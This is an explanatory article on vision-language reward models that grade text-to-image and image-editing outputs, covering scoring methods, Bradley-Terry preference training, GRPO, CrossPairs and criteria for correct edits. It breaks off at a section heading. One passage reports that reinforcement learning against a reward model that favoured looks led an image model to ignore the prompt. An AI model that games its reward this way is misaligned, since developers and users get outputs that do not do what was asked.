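# Generative reward models as judges of text-to-image and image-editing quality

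## What is a generative reward model for images?

A generative reward model for images is a vision-language model (a model that takes images and text as input and answers in text) that grades the output of an image model. It receives a request and one or more images generated for it, and writes a score or a preference, often with reasons. The word "reward" comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, receives a score for each, and learns to produce more of the kind that score highly. "Judge" is a broader term for any model that scores or compares generated images, whether or not it was trained to do so.

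### The two tasks

In text-to-image generation, an image model produces a picture from a user's written prompt. The judge receives the prompt and the candidate images. According to *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2026), a preference between candidates may depend on which objects appear, where they are relative to each other, whether each attribute is applied to the right object, and whether any text in the image matches the request.

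In instruction-based editing, the user supplies a source image and an instruction such as "make the parked car blue", and the image model returns an edited version. The judge needs the source image, the instruction and the edited image, which *Can We Perform Online RL for Image Editing without Editing Rewards?* (2026) describes as a triplet. Without the source, a judge could confirm that the car is blue, but it could not detect that the lettering on the shop sign behind the car had changed. The judge must assess both instruction following, which means that the requested change happened, and consistency, which means that everything else stayed the same. Some edits use several source images; the editing tasks that Hu and colleagues collected have up to three, which the model may have to combine into one.

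### What people use a judge for

*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) lists four uses for a function that scores images, all of them still current. One is ranking image models. A researcher runs each model on the same prompts, scores every image, and compares the models' average scores.

Another is best-of-N selection, which generates N images x₁ to x_N for one prompt c and keeps the image xᵢ with the highest judge's score r(xᵢ, c). *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) illustrated this by picking the top image out of 64. The image model does not change, but it has to generate 64 images for the user to get one.

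Judges also filter training data. In *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation*, Wang, Zang and colleagues (2025) generate N images for a prompt and split them into N/2 pairs. The judge picks a winner in each pair, then scores every image individually. The highest-scoring winner and the lowest-scoring loser form a preference pair (two images made for the same input, with a label marking the better one) without anyone having to look at either image.

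The remaining use is reinforcement learning, where the judge's score becomes the thing the image model learns to raise. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, write the usual goal as making

average of r(x, c) − β · KL

as large as possible. The first term is the judge's average score over prompts and generated images. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the image model has drifted from the model it started as, and β sets how heavily drift counts. This use puts the most strain on a judge, because the images it must score keep changing in response to its own scores.

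### From similarity scores to written verdicts

This line of work began with *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021), which introduced a way to measure how well a caption fits a photograph without comparing it to human-written captions. The metric uses CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-caption pairs from the web, to turn the image and the caption each into a list of numbers. The score is the cosine similarity of the two lists, with negative values set to zero, multiplied by 2.5. The multiplication only rescales the raw similarities, which ran from about zero to 0.4, to cover most of the range from 0 to 1. Researchers in image generation then held the text fixed and scored the image instead.

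Similarity to a text is a narrow thing to measure, though. It contains no record of what people like, and it takes in only one image, so it cannot register that an edit changed too much. In 2023 three groups tackled the missing preferences by training on human choices:

- Xu and colleagues had hired annotators rank between four and nine images per prompt, which gave 136,892 compared pairs, and trained ImageReward on them.
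- Kirstain and colleagues built a web application in which users wrote their own prompts and chose between two results at a time. They trained PickScore on more than half a million such choices.
- Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, employed 57 contractors, collected 798,090 choices and trained the score known as HPSv2.

The groups disagreed about whose choices to collect. Kirstain's group argued that only the person who wrote a prompt knows what picture they had in mind, so a hired annotator has to guess. The groups that hired contractors answered that using anonymous web users makes it difficult to control quality and analyze bias. Both points seem right, though they favor different sources of data. All three models, however, output a single number with no explanation.

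Written verdicts appeared at the end of that year with *VIEScore* (Ku, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), which required no training. It gives general-purpose models such as GPT-4V the images and written rating rules, and the models return scores from 0 to 10 with a short rationale. Only the rules change between tasks. For text-to-image generation, the model rates how well the image follows the prompt; for editing, it gives one score for the success of the edit and another for overediting. Separate rules cover naturalness and visible defects, and a fixed formula combines these scores into an overall score.

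Researchers then trained models to write verdicts. To build UnifiedReward, Wang and colleagues gathered about 236,000 examples from existing image and video datasets and fine-tuned a vision-language model to write either a rating or a sentence identifying the better of two candidates. The model also learned from written justifications where the datasets had them. More recently, Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RubricRM*, trained a judge that first writes a rubric for each request, with weighted criteria and score levels, and then scores both candidates against it.

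Scalar models are still being built, now on the same vision-language models that the written judges use. In *Multimodal LLMs as Customized Reward Models for Text-to-Image Generation*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed their model's ability to write and instead read a score from its internal state, because long instructions and written answers take time.

### A scalar and a generative judge on one example

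In one example from the training material for *RewardDance* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), the prompt specifies a dog with white ears. Image 1 shows a dog with black ears, and Image 2 shows a dog with white ears.

A scalar reward model receives the prompt and one image. The network condenses them into an internal list of numbers, and an added scoring layer turns that list into a single score. PickScore and HPSv2 use CLIP's similarity instead of an added layer, but they also output a single number. If Image 1 scores 0.4 and Image 2, in a separate run, scores 1.2, Image 2 wins, but the output includes nothing about ears.

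A generative reward model can receive two images together with the prompt and an instruction to judge, using listed criteria, whether Image 2 is better than Image 1. In the RewardDance example, the model outputs "Yes", followed by an explanation that the dog in Image 1 has black ears, which do not match the prompt. A developer who doubts the verdict can check the explanation against the image.

Best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning still need a number, and there are two common ways to get one from text. The simpler way is to have the judge write a score and then read it off. *Unified Thinker* (2026) describes a judge that does this for both tasks. It gives a text-to-image result three whole-number scores from 0 to 2, for match with the prompt, realism and aesthetic quality, and the reward is their mean. It gives an edit three scores from 1 to 5, for unchanged regions, match with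 the intended result, and plausibility. The drawback is that such scores are coarse. Three scores from 0 to 2 have only seven possible totals, so many images of different quality will tie.

The other way uses the probabilities inside the model. Before writing each token (a word or piece of a word), a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In the simplest version, Su and colleagues show the model the image, ask "Is this a good image of" the prompt, and take the probability of "Yes" as the reward. If the model puts 0.83 on "Yes" for one image and 0.79 for another, the first ranks higher, although the written answer would be "Yes" both times. The reward is continuous, and a developer can calculate how a small change in the image would affect it. This matters for training methods that pass gradients from the judge back into the image model, such as the one Wu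 and colleagues use with RewardDance.

It matters whether a judge gives its answer or its reasons first. A language model writes from left to right, so reasons that follow an answer cannot have influenced it. The RewardDance team trained their judge on both orders, but for speed they put the answer first when using it as a reward. The reward is then available after a single token and doesn't depend on any explanation that follows. In VIEScore, Ku and colleagues define the rationale as coming before the score, but the output template in their appendix lists the score first.

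Papers differ on which reward models they call generative. RewardDance counts the probability of "yes" as a generative reward, while Su et al. place it between the two kinds because it comes from the model's ordinary next-word predictions but is a continuous number. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey centred on language models, reserves "generative" for models that produce written critiques and uses "semi-scalar" for models that output both a critique and a number. In the strict sense, a generative reward model gives its verdict as text, though the same model's token probabilities can be used to get a finer-grained score.

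### The Bradley-Terry model

Scalar judges score images one at a time, whereas people's labels mostly come as choices between two. The Bradley-Terry model, from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons, connects them. If r_A and r_B are the rewards of two images made for the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ converts any difference in reward into a probability between 0 and 1. If the white-eared dog (A) has a reward of 1.2 and the black-eared dog (B) has a reward of 0.4, the difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) = 1/(1 + e^(−0.8)) ≈ 1/1.449 ≈ 0.69. The model therefore predicts that people would choose A about 69 times in 100. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95.

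The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards. Rewards of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same 0.69, so a reward of 1.2 means nothing by itself, and raw scores from two different judges are not comparable. To train a scalar judge, researchers adjust it so that the formula assigns high probability to the choices people made. The penalty for each labelled pair is the negative logarithm of the probability of the annotator's choice. Here it would be about 0.37 for A and about 1.17 for B.

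This makes the substantial assumption that an image's quality doesn't depend on what it is compared with, since the reward r_A depends only on the prompt and image A. That is often a fair approximation, but it can fail. A viewer might overlook black ears on a dog shown alone but notice them beside a dog with white ears. Group preferences can also be circular. Suppose three people rank three images, from best to worst, as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so no three reward values can reproduce the majority preferences.

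One fix is to give each image more than one number. Zhou and colleagues offer a version of their judge built on the General Preference Model. In the model's two-number form, image A has (a₁, a₂), image B has (b₁, b₂), and a₁b₂ − a₂b₁ replaces the difference in rewards. If three images are represented by arrows of length 1 spaced evenly around a circle, each beats the next with a probability of about 0.70, and the last beats the first with the same probability. Because images no longer have individual scores, the group also keeps an ordinary Bradley-Terry variant for uses that need them. A generative judge that receives both images together also avoids the single-score assumption, since its verdict on A can depend on B.

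### Showing the judge one image, two or all of them

A pointwise judge, such as CLIPScore, ImageReward or VIEScore, scores each candidate on its own. The term describes how a judge is used, which can differ from how it was trained. ImageReward, for example, was trained on pairs but scores a single image.

Pairwise judging means showing the model two candidate images in one message and asking which is better. Comparing every pair among N images takes N(N − 1)/2 comparisons, or 28 for eight images. A pairwise judge can also supply a reward for a single new image by comparing it with a fixed reference image. Wu and colleagues choose the reference by generating several images with the starting model, comparing them, and keeping a top-ranked image.

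Listwise judging means showing all the candidates in one message and asking for a ranking or a full set of scores. Human annotators often work this way because one ranking gives many pairwise comparisons. For HPSv2's training data, annotators ranked four images at a time, so each ranking yielded six comparisons.

### Preference accuracy

Preference accuracy is the share of labelled preference pairs on which the judge picks the image that people preferred. Random guessing gives about 50%. Kirstain and colleagues allow ties and award half a point when either the person or the judge, but not both, declares a tie. Hu and colleagues show each pair twice, swapping the order of the images the second time, and count both answers, so that a judge that always favours the first image cannot score well. Two accuracies are comparable only if the pairs and the counting rules are the same.

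### GRPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that rewards each sample relative to the others made for the same input. The image model makes a group of images for one prompt, the judge scores them all, and each image receives an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5 have a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of about 0.14, so the advantages are about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training then makes images like the first more likely and images like the last less likely. If all four rewards tie, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Coarse written scores make such ties more likely. Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify small differences. Rewards of 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.69 produce practically the same advantages as before,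 so a trivial difference or a small error by the judge can affect training as much as a large, real difference. GRPO can also train the judge itself, as Kan and colleagues do with RubricRM. The samples are then written verdicts, and the reward measures how closely their scores match reference scores.

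## Why is it hard to tell whether an image follows its prompt?

To check an image against the prompt "a red cube on a blue ball", a judge has to find a cube and a ball, confirm that there is one of each, check that each colour is on the right object (attribute binding), and check that the cube is on top. An image can contain a cube, a ball, something red and something blue and still be wrong, because the prompt's meaning also depends on how its words fit together.

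### What a similarity score misses

CLIPScore condenses the prompt into one list of numbers and compares it with the list for the image. CLIP often behaves as if it built the prompt's list by adding up a list for each word, though it doesn't literally do this. If it did, "a red cube on a blue ball" and "a blue cube on a red ball" would have the same list, and an image with the colours swapped would score as well as a correct one. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, note that CLIP's text encoder can act as a "bag of words" and conflate "the horse is eating the grass" with "the grass is eating the horse".

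Winoground tests whether a metric can match images to captions. It has 400 examples, each with two images and two captions that arrange the same content differently. The metric scores all four combinations of image and caption, and it passes an example only if both correct combinations score higher than both wrong ones. Random scores would pass 16.7% of the examples. People pass 85.5%, and CLIPScore passes 7.8%. CLIPScore can fall below chance because it turns each image and caption into a list of numbers and scores how close the two lists are. If the two captions have nearly the same list, the image closer to that list scores higher for both captions, even though it matches only one.

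Training on human preferences did not fix this. In the same test ImageReward passed 12.8% of the examples, PickScore 6.8% and HPSv2 4.0%.

### Splitting the prompt into questions

*TIFA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) replaced the single comparison with a list of questions. A language model picks out the elements of the prompt and writes two questions about each, with answer choices. For "a photo of three dogs", the questions might be "are there three dogs?" and "how many dogs are there?" A second language model answers the questions from the prompt alone, and the program discards any question where the two models' answers differ. A visual question answering (VQA) model then answers the remaining questions from the image, and the score is the share of its answers that match the expected ones.

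For the prompt "a red cube on a blue ball", the questions might be "Is there a cube?", "Is there a ball?", "Is the cube red?", "Is the ball blue?" and "Is the cube on the ball?" An image with the colours swapped passes three of the five and scores 0.6, while a correct image scores 1. A developer can also see from the failed questions what went wrong.

On 800 images from the generators of the time, TIFA's scores had a rank correlation of 0.60 with human ratings (1 means identical ordering), compared with 0.33 for CLIPScore. TIFA was slower because the VQA model had to answer every question separately, which took about 1.6 seconds per image.

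The method depends on the quality of its questions, though, and *Davidsonian Scene Graph* (Cho, Hu and colleagues, 2023) identifies several faults in them. "Is there a blue motorcycle?" checks two things at once, so a "no" doesn't show whether the motorcycle is missing or is the wrong colour. Asking both "is there a motorcycle?" and "what type of vehicle is this?" counts one fact twice. A VQA model may also answer that there is no motorcycle and then, to the next question, that the motorcycle is blue.

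Their method, DSG, has a language model break the prompt into the smallest checkable facts, turn each into a yes/no question, and record which questions depend on which. If there is no motorcycle, for example, the program skips the question about its colour. Experts who inspected the questions for 30 prompts judged that 96.5% of DSG's questions asked about a single fact, compared with 78.5% of TIFA's. Whether this made the final score agree better with human ratings depended on the VQA model that answered the questions. With Google's PaLI, the correlation rose from 0.43 to 0.57, but with InstructBLIP it fell from 0.46 to 0.44.

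Even when the questions are good, a model may answer them wrongly. PaLI's answers matched people's on 83.6% of DSG's questions about colour and 78.3% of those about spatial relations, but on only 67.4% of those about counts. For questions about text inside the image, they matched only 13.7% of the time, because PaLI almost always answered "yes" if the image contained any writing.

### Asking one question about the whole prompt

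Splitting a prompt into questions can also lose the detail that makes it hard. Lin and colleagues found that DSG turned the Winoground caption "someone talks on the phone angrily while another person sits happily" into questions such as "is the someone talking on the phone?", for which the answer is also yes in the wrong image.

Their alternative, VQAScore, puts the whole prompt into one question, so it needs no language model to write questions: "Does this figure show '{text}'? Please answer yes or no." The score is the probability that the model assigns to "Yes". When all three methods used LLaVA-1.5 to answer the questions, VQAScore passed 29.8% of the Winoground examples, while TIFA and DSG each passed 15.5%. VQAScore reached 46.0% with CLIP-FlanT5, a model the group trained for the purpose.

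Part of the advantage comes from using a probability instead of a written answer. LLaVA-1.5 answered "Yes" to 80% of the DSG questions on Winoground whose correct answer was "No". When a model answers "Yes" for both images, only the probabilities can rank them. *VaPR* (2025) found the same bias towards "Yes" in versions of the newer Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL.

Misperceiving the image does not seem to be the main cause of such errors. In *Describe, Don't Decide* (2026), models answered 670 questions comparing pairs of objects, and also described each object's colour or material separately. A "yes" probability calculated from the two descriptions separated true cases from false ones with an AUROC of 0.93 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). When asked directly, the models often gave the answer they were biased towards, even when their own descriptions supported the other. This supports splitting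 a prompt into separate questions, provided that they are open questions about what is in the image rather than ones that invite a "yes".

VQAScore loses information about which part of the prompt the image got wrong. A developer can't tell from a score of 0.4 for the cube and ball whether the colours or the positions are wrong, and one small error in an image with a long prompt may barely change the probability.

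### Where these methods stand now

The figures above come from models that are now obsolete. *DEPICT* (Ramos, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reran the methods on current ones, including the open vision-language model Qwen3.5-27B. It also tested Soft-TIFA, introduced in *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025). Soft-TIFA splits the prompt into questions but averages the probabilities of "Yes" instead of counting answers. In the table, the first three columns are rank correlations with human ratings of how well images match their prompts, and the last two are accuracies.

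| Method, on Qwen3.5-27B | GenAI-Bench | TIFA160 | RichHF-18K | Winoground | NegBench (negation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSG | 0.549 | 0.673 | 0.594 | 44.5% | 34.7% |
| Soft-TIFA | 0.546 | 0.762 | 0.636 | 64.8% | 19.1% |
| VQAScore | 0.698 | 0.737 | 0.656 | 75.5% | 84.7% |
| DEPICT | 0.720 | 0.780 | 0.667 | 74.5% | 86.9% |

Much of the progress came from better underlying models. VQAScore has risen from 46.0% to 75.5% on Winoground, within ten points of human performance, with no change to the method. Neither approach is better on every benchmark. Soft-TIFA scores higher than VQAScore on TIFA160 but much lower on GenAI-Bench, whose prompts involve more comparison, counting and logic.

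The low scores on negation have a specific cause. DSG and Soft-TIFA assume that the right answer to every question is "Yes". For the prompt "a kitchen with no chairs", the question may be "are there chairs?", and a correct image then loses points for the correct answer. DEPICT removes the assumption by having the model answer each question twice, once from the image and once from the prompt alone. It then calculates

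agreement = p(image) · p(prompt) + q(image) · q(prompt),

where p is the probability of "Yes" and q the probability of "No". Suppose that the model puts 0.95 on "No" when it reads the prompt and 0.90 on "No" when it looks at a chairless kitchen. The old rule gives the image 0.10. The new one gives it 0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.86. On identical questions, this change alone raised accuracy on NegBench from 19.1% to 88.3%.

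DEPICT then averages the agreement score with VQAScore. The two scores rank GenAI-Bench images differently in 19% of comparisons, so each can correct some of the other's mistakes. The gain over VQAScore is modest and disappears on Winoground's short captions. Using one model for both answers is also risky, because a mistake it makes twice looks like agreement.

Proprietary models answer questions about images well. In *GenOlympiad* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash reached the same pass or fail verdict as the majority of three annotators on 348 of 365 questions, or 95.3%. On 117 questions that called for supporting evidence, it matched people 68.4% of the time when it answered directly and 91.5% when an added step grounded the answer in evidence. *UniGenBench++* (2025) sorted 168 disagreements between Gemini and people by cause and attributed 53.0% to composition and relations. Another 21.4% involved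 borderline visual evidence.

Even a perfect check of whether an image follows its prompt would not fully measure the image's quality. *DynEval* (2026) gives examples of badly distorted images that received high scores from prompt-following metrics but low ratings from people. Hu and colleagues found that VQAScore picks the preferred image in only 58.3% of the text-to-image pairs in Multimodal RewardBench 2. This is partly because the labels reflect people's overall preference. Reward models trained on human choices are meant to cover both appearance and correctness.

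### Holding the image fixed

Su and colleagues tested whether such reward models can in fact read an image. An ordinary preference pair is a poor test of this, because a judge can pick the right image for its sharpness or lighting. They therefore kept the image the same and offered two prompts, one correct and one wrong. A model passes if its reward is higher for the correct one:

r(x, correct prompt) > r(x, wrong prompt).

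The image's beauty can't help, since there is only one image. Guessing gives 50%, so the Winoground figures here are not comparable with those above, which required four scores to be ordered correctly. The other tests cover spatial relations (WhatsUp and the relation part of CV-Bench) and counting (the count part of CV-Bench). Preference accuracy is measured on the ImageReward test set. All figures are percentages.

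| Model | Preference accuracy | Winoground | CV-Bench relation | WhatsUp | CV-Bench count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 57.1 | 55.4 | 53.5 | 48.9 | 57.8 |
| ImageReward | 65.1 | 56.8 | 51.8 | 52.0 | 55.6 |
| PickScore | 61.6 | 54.6 | 51.7 | 50.6 | 52.8 |
| HPSv2 | 65.7 | 54.2 | 48.9 | 50.0 | 56.2 |
| HPSv3 | 66.8 | 66.9 | 79.1 | 85.9 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untuned | 56.6 | 83.4 | 89.2 | 97.0 | 70.5 |

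The older reward models score close to chance on all four visual tests. They do much better when the wrong prompt adds something that isn't in the image. ImageReward gets 96.1% on those questions, which a model can answer without using word order.

The last two rows are more worrying. HPSv3, a later scalar reward model, is Qwen2.5-VL-7B fine-tuned on more than a million preference pairs. The fine-tuning raised preference accuracy by about 10 points but lowered the Winoground score by 16.5, so a model that had been good at reading images lost much of that ability.

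### Why preference pairs teach looks

Su and colleagues blame the data. The images in an ordinary preference pair differ in style, defects and correctness all at once, and the label doesn't reveal which difference decided the matter. Their argument splits the reward into two parts:

r(x, c) = a(x) + m(x, c).

Here a(x) is the image's average reward over all prompts, which captures looks, and m(x, c) is what remains, which captures the match with this particular prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model, training on a pair depends on the difference between the two rewards:

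[a(winner) − a(loser)] + [m(winner, c) − m(loser, c)].

Suppose the winning image is both prettier and more faithful to the prompt. A judge that scores the two images 2 and 1 for looks, and 0 each for match to the prompt, gives the annotator's choice a probability of σ(1) ≈ 0.73. Training rewards this judge even though it ignored the prompt. More pairs of the same kind would not remove the shortcut. This is consistent with HPSv3's results: after training on a much larger dataset, it was worse at reading images than the model it started from.

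After reinforcement learning with HPSv3 as the reward, an image model given a prompt for a flat vector logo on a white background produced a photorealistic portrait on a black one.

### Three remedies that fell short

Gentler training might preserve an ability that training otherwise erodes, so the group tried three such methods on Qwen3-2B, a smaller vision-language model, using the ImageReward preference pairs.

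Training can be restricted by using low-rank adaptation, which trains only a small set of added parameters, or by tuning only the last four layers instead of the last nine. Both methods preserved slightly more visual understanding but reduced preference accuracy somewhat, and neither came near the untuned model's visual understanding. Stopping training sooner would not have helped, because early checkpoints did worse on the visual tests than later ones.

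The group also tried weight merging, which mixes the parameters of the tuned and untuned models to try to keep the strengths of both. No mixture beat the fully tuned model on preferences, and on the visual tests, mixtures scored below the weighted average of the two models' scores.

Calibrating the "Yes" probability came closest. This method trains the model to give preferred images a higher probability of "Yes" instead of adding a scoring layer. The model's visual understanding stayed far better than the ordinary scalar model's, but its preference accuracy was about 2 points lower. The formula may be partly responsible. Two probabilities can differ by at most 1, so the Bradley-Terry model can't assign any choice a probability above σ(1) ≈ 0.73, however obvious the choice is.

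### CrossPairs

The remedy that worked turned the test into training data. A CrossPair is one image with a correct and an incorrect prompt. The looks term a(x) is then the same on both sides and cancels, which leaves only

m(x, correct prompt) − m(x, wrong prompt).

A judge that has learned to assess only how images look gets a difference of zero and a probability of 0.5, and it can improve only by relating the prompt to the image.

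Such pairs are easy to make, because existing datasets of questions about images already contain the correct descriptions. Su and colleagues made the wrong ones using rules that swapped attributes between objects, reversed relations such as left and right, and changed counts by one. One source already had suitable opposites, such as "a black mug with red liquid" and "a red mug with black liquid". The final mixture had 37,444 CrossPairs and 119,765 ordinary preference pairs, and they trained the model on all of them with the same Bradley-Terry loss.

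| Version of Qwen3-2B | Preference accuracy | Mean of eight visual tests | Winoground | CV-Bench relation | WhatsUp | CV-Bench count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 55.3 | 85.4 | 75.9 | 87.3 | 91.2 | 60.4 |
| Preference pairs only | 66.3 | 78.4 | 66.8 | 78.9 | 73.2 | 59.0 |
| With CrossPairs | 66.3 | 85.3 | 71.6 | 74.5 | 92.2 | 71.7 |

On average, CrossPairs restored almost all of the lost understanding without reducing preference accuracy. That average includes an 11-point gain in counting over the untuned model, which offsets a Winoground score that is still 4 points lower. On CV-Bench's relation questions, the model did worse with CrossPairs than without them.

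The pairing seems to matter, not just the extra data. Training on the same visual datasets formatted as ordinary question answering, alongside the preference pairs, gave a visual average of 82.2% and a preference accuracy of 65.2%. The main pattern also held for SmolVLM2, a different vision-language model, whose visual average fell from 76.1% to 69.4% with preference pairs alone and recovered to 73.6% with CrossPairs.

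CrossPairs may replace one shortcut with another. Holding the image fixed cancels whatever depends on the image alone, but not what depends on the prompt alone, so if the wrong prompts tended to sound odd, a model could learn to spot odd prompts. The best evidence that the model learns more than this comes from MJ-Bench, where the prompt is fixed and people have labelled which of two generated images follows it better. There, CrossPairs raised accuracy from 62.4% to 68.0%. Accuracy also rose on prompts about actions, which none of the rules for making wrong prompts had targeted.

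### What better reading does for the images

Su and colleagues then used the judge to improve image models and measured the results on GenEval, a benchmark of prompts about objects, colours, counts and positions. In best-of-N selection, their judge beat the other reward models by 4.0% on average, but its lead over the best competitor was smaller. With 50 candidate images from SD-Turbo, it reached 64.5%, against 62.4% for HPSv3. With FLUX.1-Schnell, it reached 78.1%, against 75.7% for plain CLIP. With four or eight candidates, its lead over the best competitor was within sampling noise.

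In reinforcement learning, the average lead was 5.5%. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium reached 61.5% after 50 iterations of training with the CrossPairs judge. With the preference-only version of the same judge, it fell from about 46% at iteration 10 to about 39% at iteration 50. The two judges had identical preference accuracy on the ImageReward test set, so that accuracy could not have been used to predict the difference. An automatic predictor of aesthetic quality gave images from the two training runs about the same scores.

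GenEval is itself an ageing automatic judge. It relies on CLIP and on an object detector trained on ordinary photographs, and Kamath and colleagues showed that its verdicts drift further from people's as image models improve. In *EPIC* (2026), GenEval failed 227 images made with the paper's method, but GPT-5.5 judged that 190 of them (83.7%) satisfied the prompt. The image models in the CrossPairs experiments are older and weaker, so the drift is probably smaller there, but leads of two or three points still deserve some caution.

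CrossPairs combine looks and correctness in a single number, but developers can also score them separately. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a preference model that was trained on about 5 million votes and "does not explicitly monitor the prompt adherence". The training recipe therefore adds one score for whether the requested content is present and another that penalizes unwanted additions. Developers then don't have to rely on preference data to teach prompt adherence, which it does poorly, but they have to decide how much each score should count.

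### What the tests leave out

The visual tests cover composition, position and counting, mostly with short descriptions. They don't check whether a sign in the image has the right words, so a judge could pass every test in the tables and still accept a misspelled poster. Apart from style, text in images was PaLI's weakest category by far, and it still accounts for some of the disagreements between Gemini and people.

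Judges may also lack the world knowledge a prompt requires. If a prompt names a particular building, a historical costume or an artist's style, a judge can't tell whether the image matches unless it has learned what that thing looks like. Human labels are less reliable for such prompts too. Cho and colleagues found that ordinary raters often lacked the knowledge to decide whether an image was in the style of Studio Ghibli, and that they disagreed about whether a picture was "highly detailed".

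Su and colleagues trained only scalar judges with CrossPairs. They also tested UnifiedReward, which generates its ratings as text. It averaged 77.2% on the visual tests, slightly above HPSv3, and its preference accuracy was 60.0%. They expect CrossPairs to help judges of this kind too, but nobody has shown this yet.

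## What makes an image edit correctly applied?

A judge of image edits can compare the result with the source image to see what changed, which isn't possible for an image made from a prompt alone. But the judge must also decide what should have changed, and the instruction only partly specifies that. For example, "Remove the second cup from the left" specifies one change, and the judge must work out what should stay the same and what else has to change because the cup is gone.

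### Four conditions

A correct edit meets four conditions:

- The requested change happens, to the right thing and to the right degree. If the user asks for a slightly darker sofa, a black one is wrong.
- Everything else stays the same.
- The result looks sound, without warped edges, smeared textures or extra fingers.
- Whatever follows from the change happens too. If a lamp goes, so does the light it cast on the wall.

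"Everything else" includes parts of the edited object. In an example from *GEditBench v2* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), replacing a cotton shirt with a silk one should change the texture and sheen but not the wearer's identity or the background lighting. *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026), a pair of benchmarks for editing models and their judges, therefore checks the identity of the edited object as well as the regions outside the edit. If a car turns blue but also becomes a different model, the edit is inconsistent even if the background is unchanged.

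*PICABench* (Pu, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025) sorts the consequences of an edit into eight kinds. Four concern light: shadows, reflections, refraction through glass or water, and the glow of light sources. Two concern mechanics. Objects should bend or stay rigid as their material requires, and whatever rested on a removed object should not hang in the air. The other two are changes of state, either across the whole scene, as when summer becomes winter, or in one place, as when ice melts. Removing an object also exposes whatever was behind it, which the image model has to fill in.

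### Why comparing pixels cannot decide correctness

The requirement that nothing else changes conflicts with the requirement that whatever follows from the edit changes too. For example, removing a cup also requires removing its shadow, even if the instruction only refers to the cup.

Suppose the instruction is to remove a cup that covers 2% of the picture and casts a shadow over another 1%. A correct edit changes 3% of the pixels, an edit that leaves the shadow behind changes 2%, and an image returned untouched changes none. A score that rewards fewer changed pixels would rank the untouched image first and the correct edit last. Masking out the cup and comparing only the rest doesn't help much, because the correct edit still differs from the source in 1% of the picture, while the edit with the leftover shadow doesn't differ at all. To fix this, the mask would also have to cover the shadow,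 any reflection in the tabletop and any tint the cup cast on the object next to it. Someone would have to work out where all of these are, which is a large part of the judgement that the pixel comparison was supposed to replace.

Comparing the result with a reference image also fails, because an edit can be correct without matching it. The wood grain behind the cup, for example, could continue in countless ways. Measures that compare images by neural-network features instead of raw pixels, such as LPIPS, allow more variation, but Ku and colleagues found in 2023 that LPIPS was a weak guide to the quality of edits. Such measures are still useful as evidence, since a colour change in a far corner of the room probably means something has gone wrong.

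Pu and colleagues instead ask about the places where a consequence should be visible. For each of 900 edits, annotators mark the important regions of the source image, GPT-5 writes four or five yes/no questions about them, and people review the questions. A vision-language model then answers each question from the marked region of the edited image. For the cup, a question might be "Is there a shadow on the table where the cup stood?", with "no" as the expected answer. The score is the share of answers that match the expected ones. The group chose this method because general questions such as "Is this edit correct?" often produced vague or invented answers. But people have to mark up every source image, which is practical for 900 test cases but expensive for the tens of thousands of instructions that developers use to train an image model.

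### One instruction, four results

Suppose an image model is given a photograph of four cups in a row on a wooden table and the instruction "remove the second cup from the left". It might return the photograph unchanged, remove the wrong cup, remove the correct cup but redraw the table, or remove the correct cup but leave its shadow.

VIEScore groups its four scores for an edit into two aspects. Semantic consistency (SC) covers success and overediting, where a high score means that little else changed. Perceptual quality (PQ) covers naturalness and freedom from defects, which the judge rates from the edited image alone. The overall score is

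√(SC · PQ),

where SC is the lower of the first two scores and PQ is the lower of the other two. The scores below are invented for illustration.

| Result | Success | Little overediting | Naturalness | Few defects | Plain average | VIEScore rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image unchanged | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7.50 | 0.0 |
| Wrong cup removed | 1 | 7 | 9 | 9 | 6.50 | 3.0 |
| Right cup removed, table redrawn | 9 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 7.00 | 4.9 |
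| Right cup removed, shadow left | 9 | 9 | 4 | 7 | 7.25 | 6.0 |

The plain average ranks the unchanged photograph first because its three full scores for preservation and picture quality outweigh its zero for success. A developer who used this average for best-of-N selection would return users' photographs unedited. The VIEScore rule ranks the unchanged photograph last and the image with the leftover shadow, probably the easiest fault to repair, first.

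Taking the lowest score does more than the square root to rank the edit above the unchanged image. If SC and PQ were each the average of their two scores, the unchanged image would get √(5 × 10) ≈ 7.07 and the edit with the leftover shadow √(9 × 5.5) ≈ 7.04, so the unchanged image would still rank higher. Ku and colleagues take the minimum because an image should meet every criterion, and a high score on one should not make up for failing another. The geometric mean has a similar effect between SC and PQ, so a beautiful picture can't fully compensate for a failed edit.

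The rule also discards information. The image with the wrong cup removed scores 3.0 whether its overediting score is 7 or 2, because its success score is lower than both. Any two results with a zero for success tie at zero, even if one of them has also ruined the table. The final score is also vulnerable to a single error by the judge, since one mistaken zero cancels every other score.

### How EditScore separates the conditions

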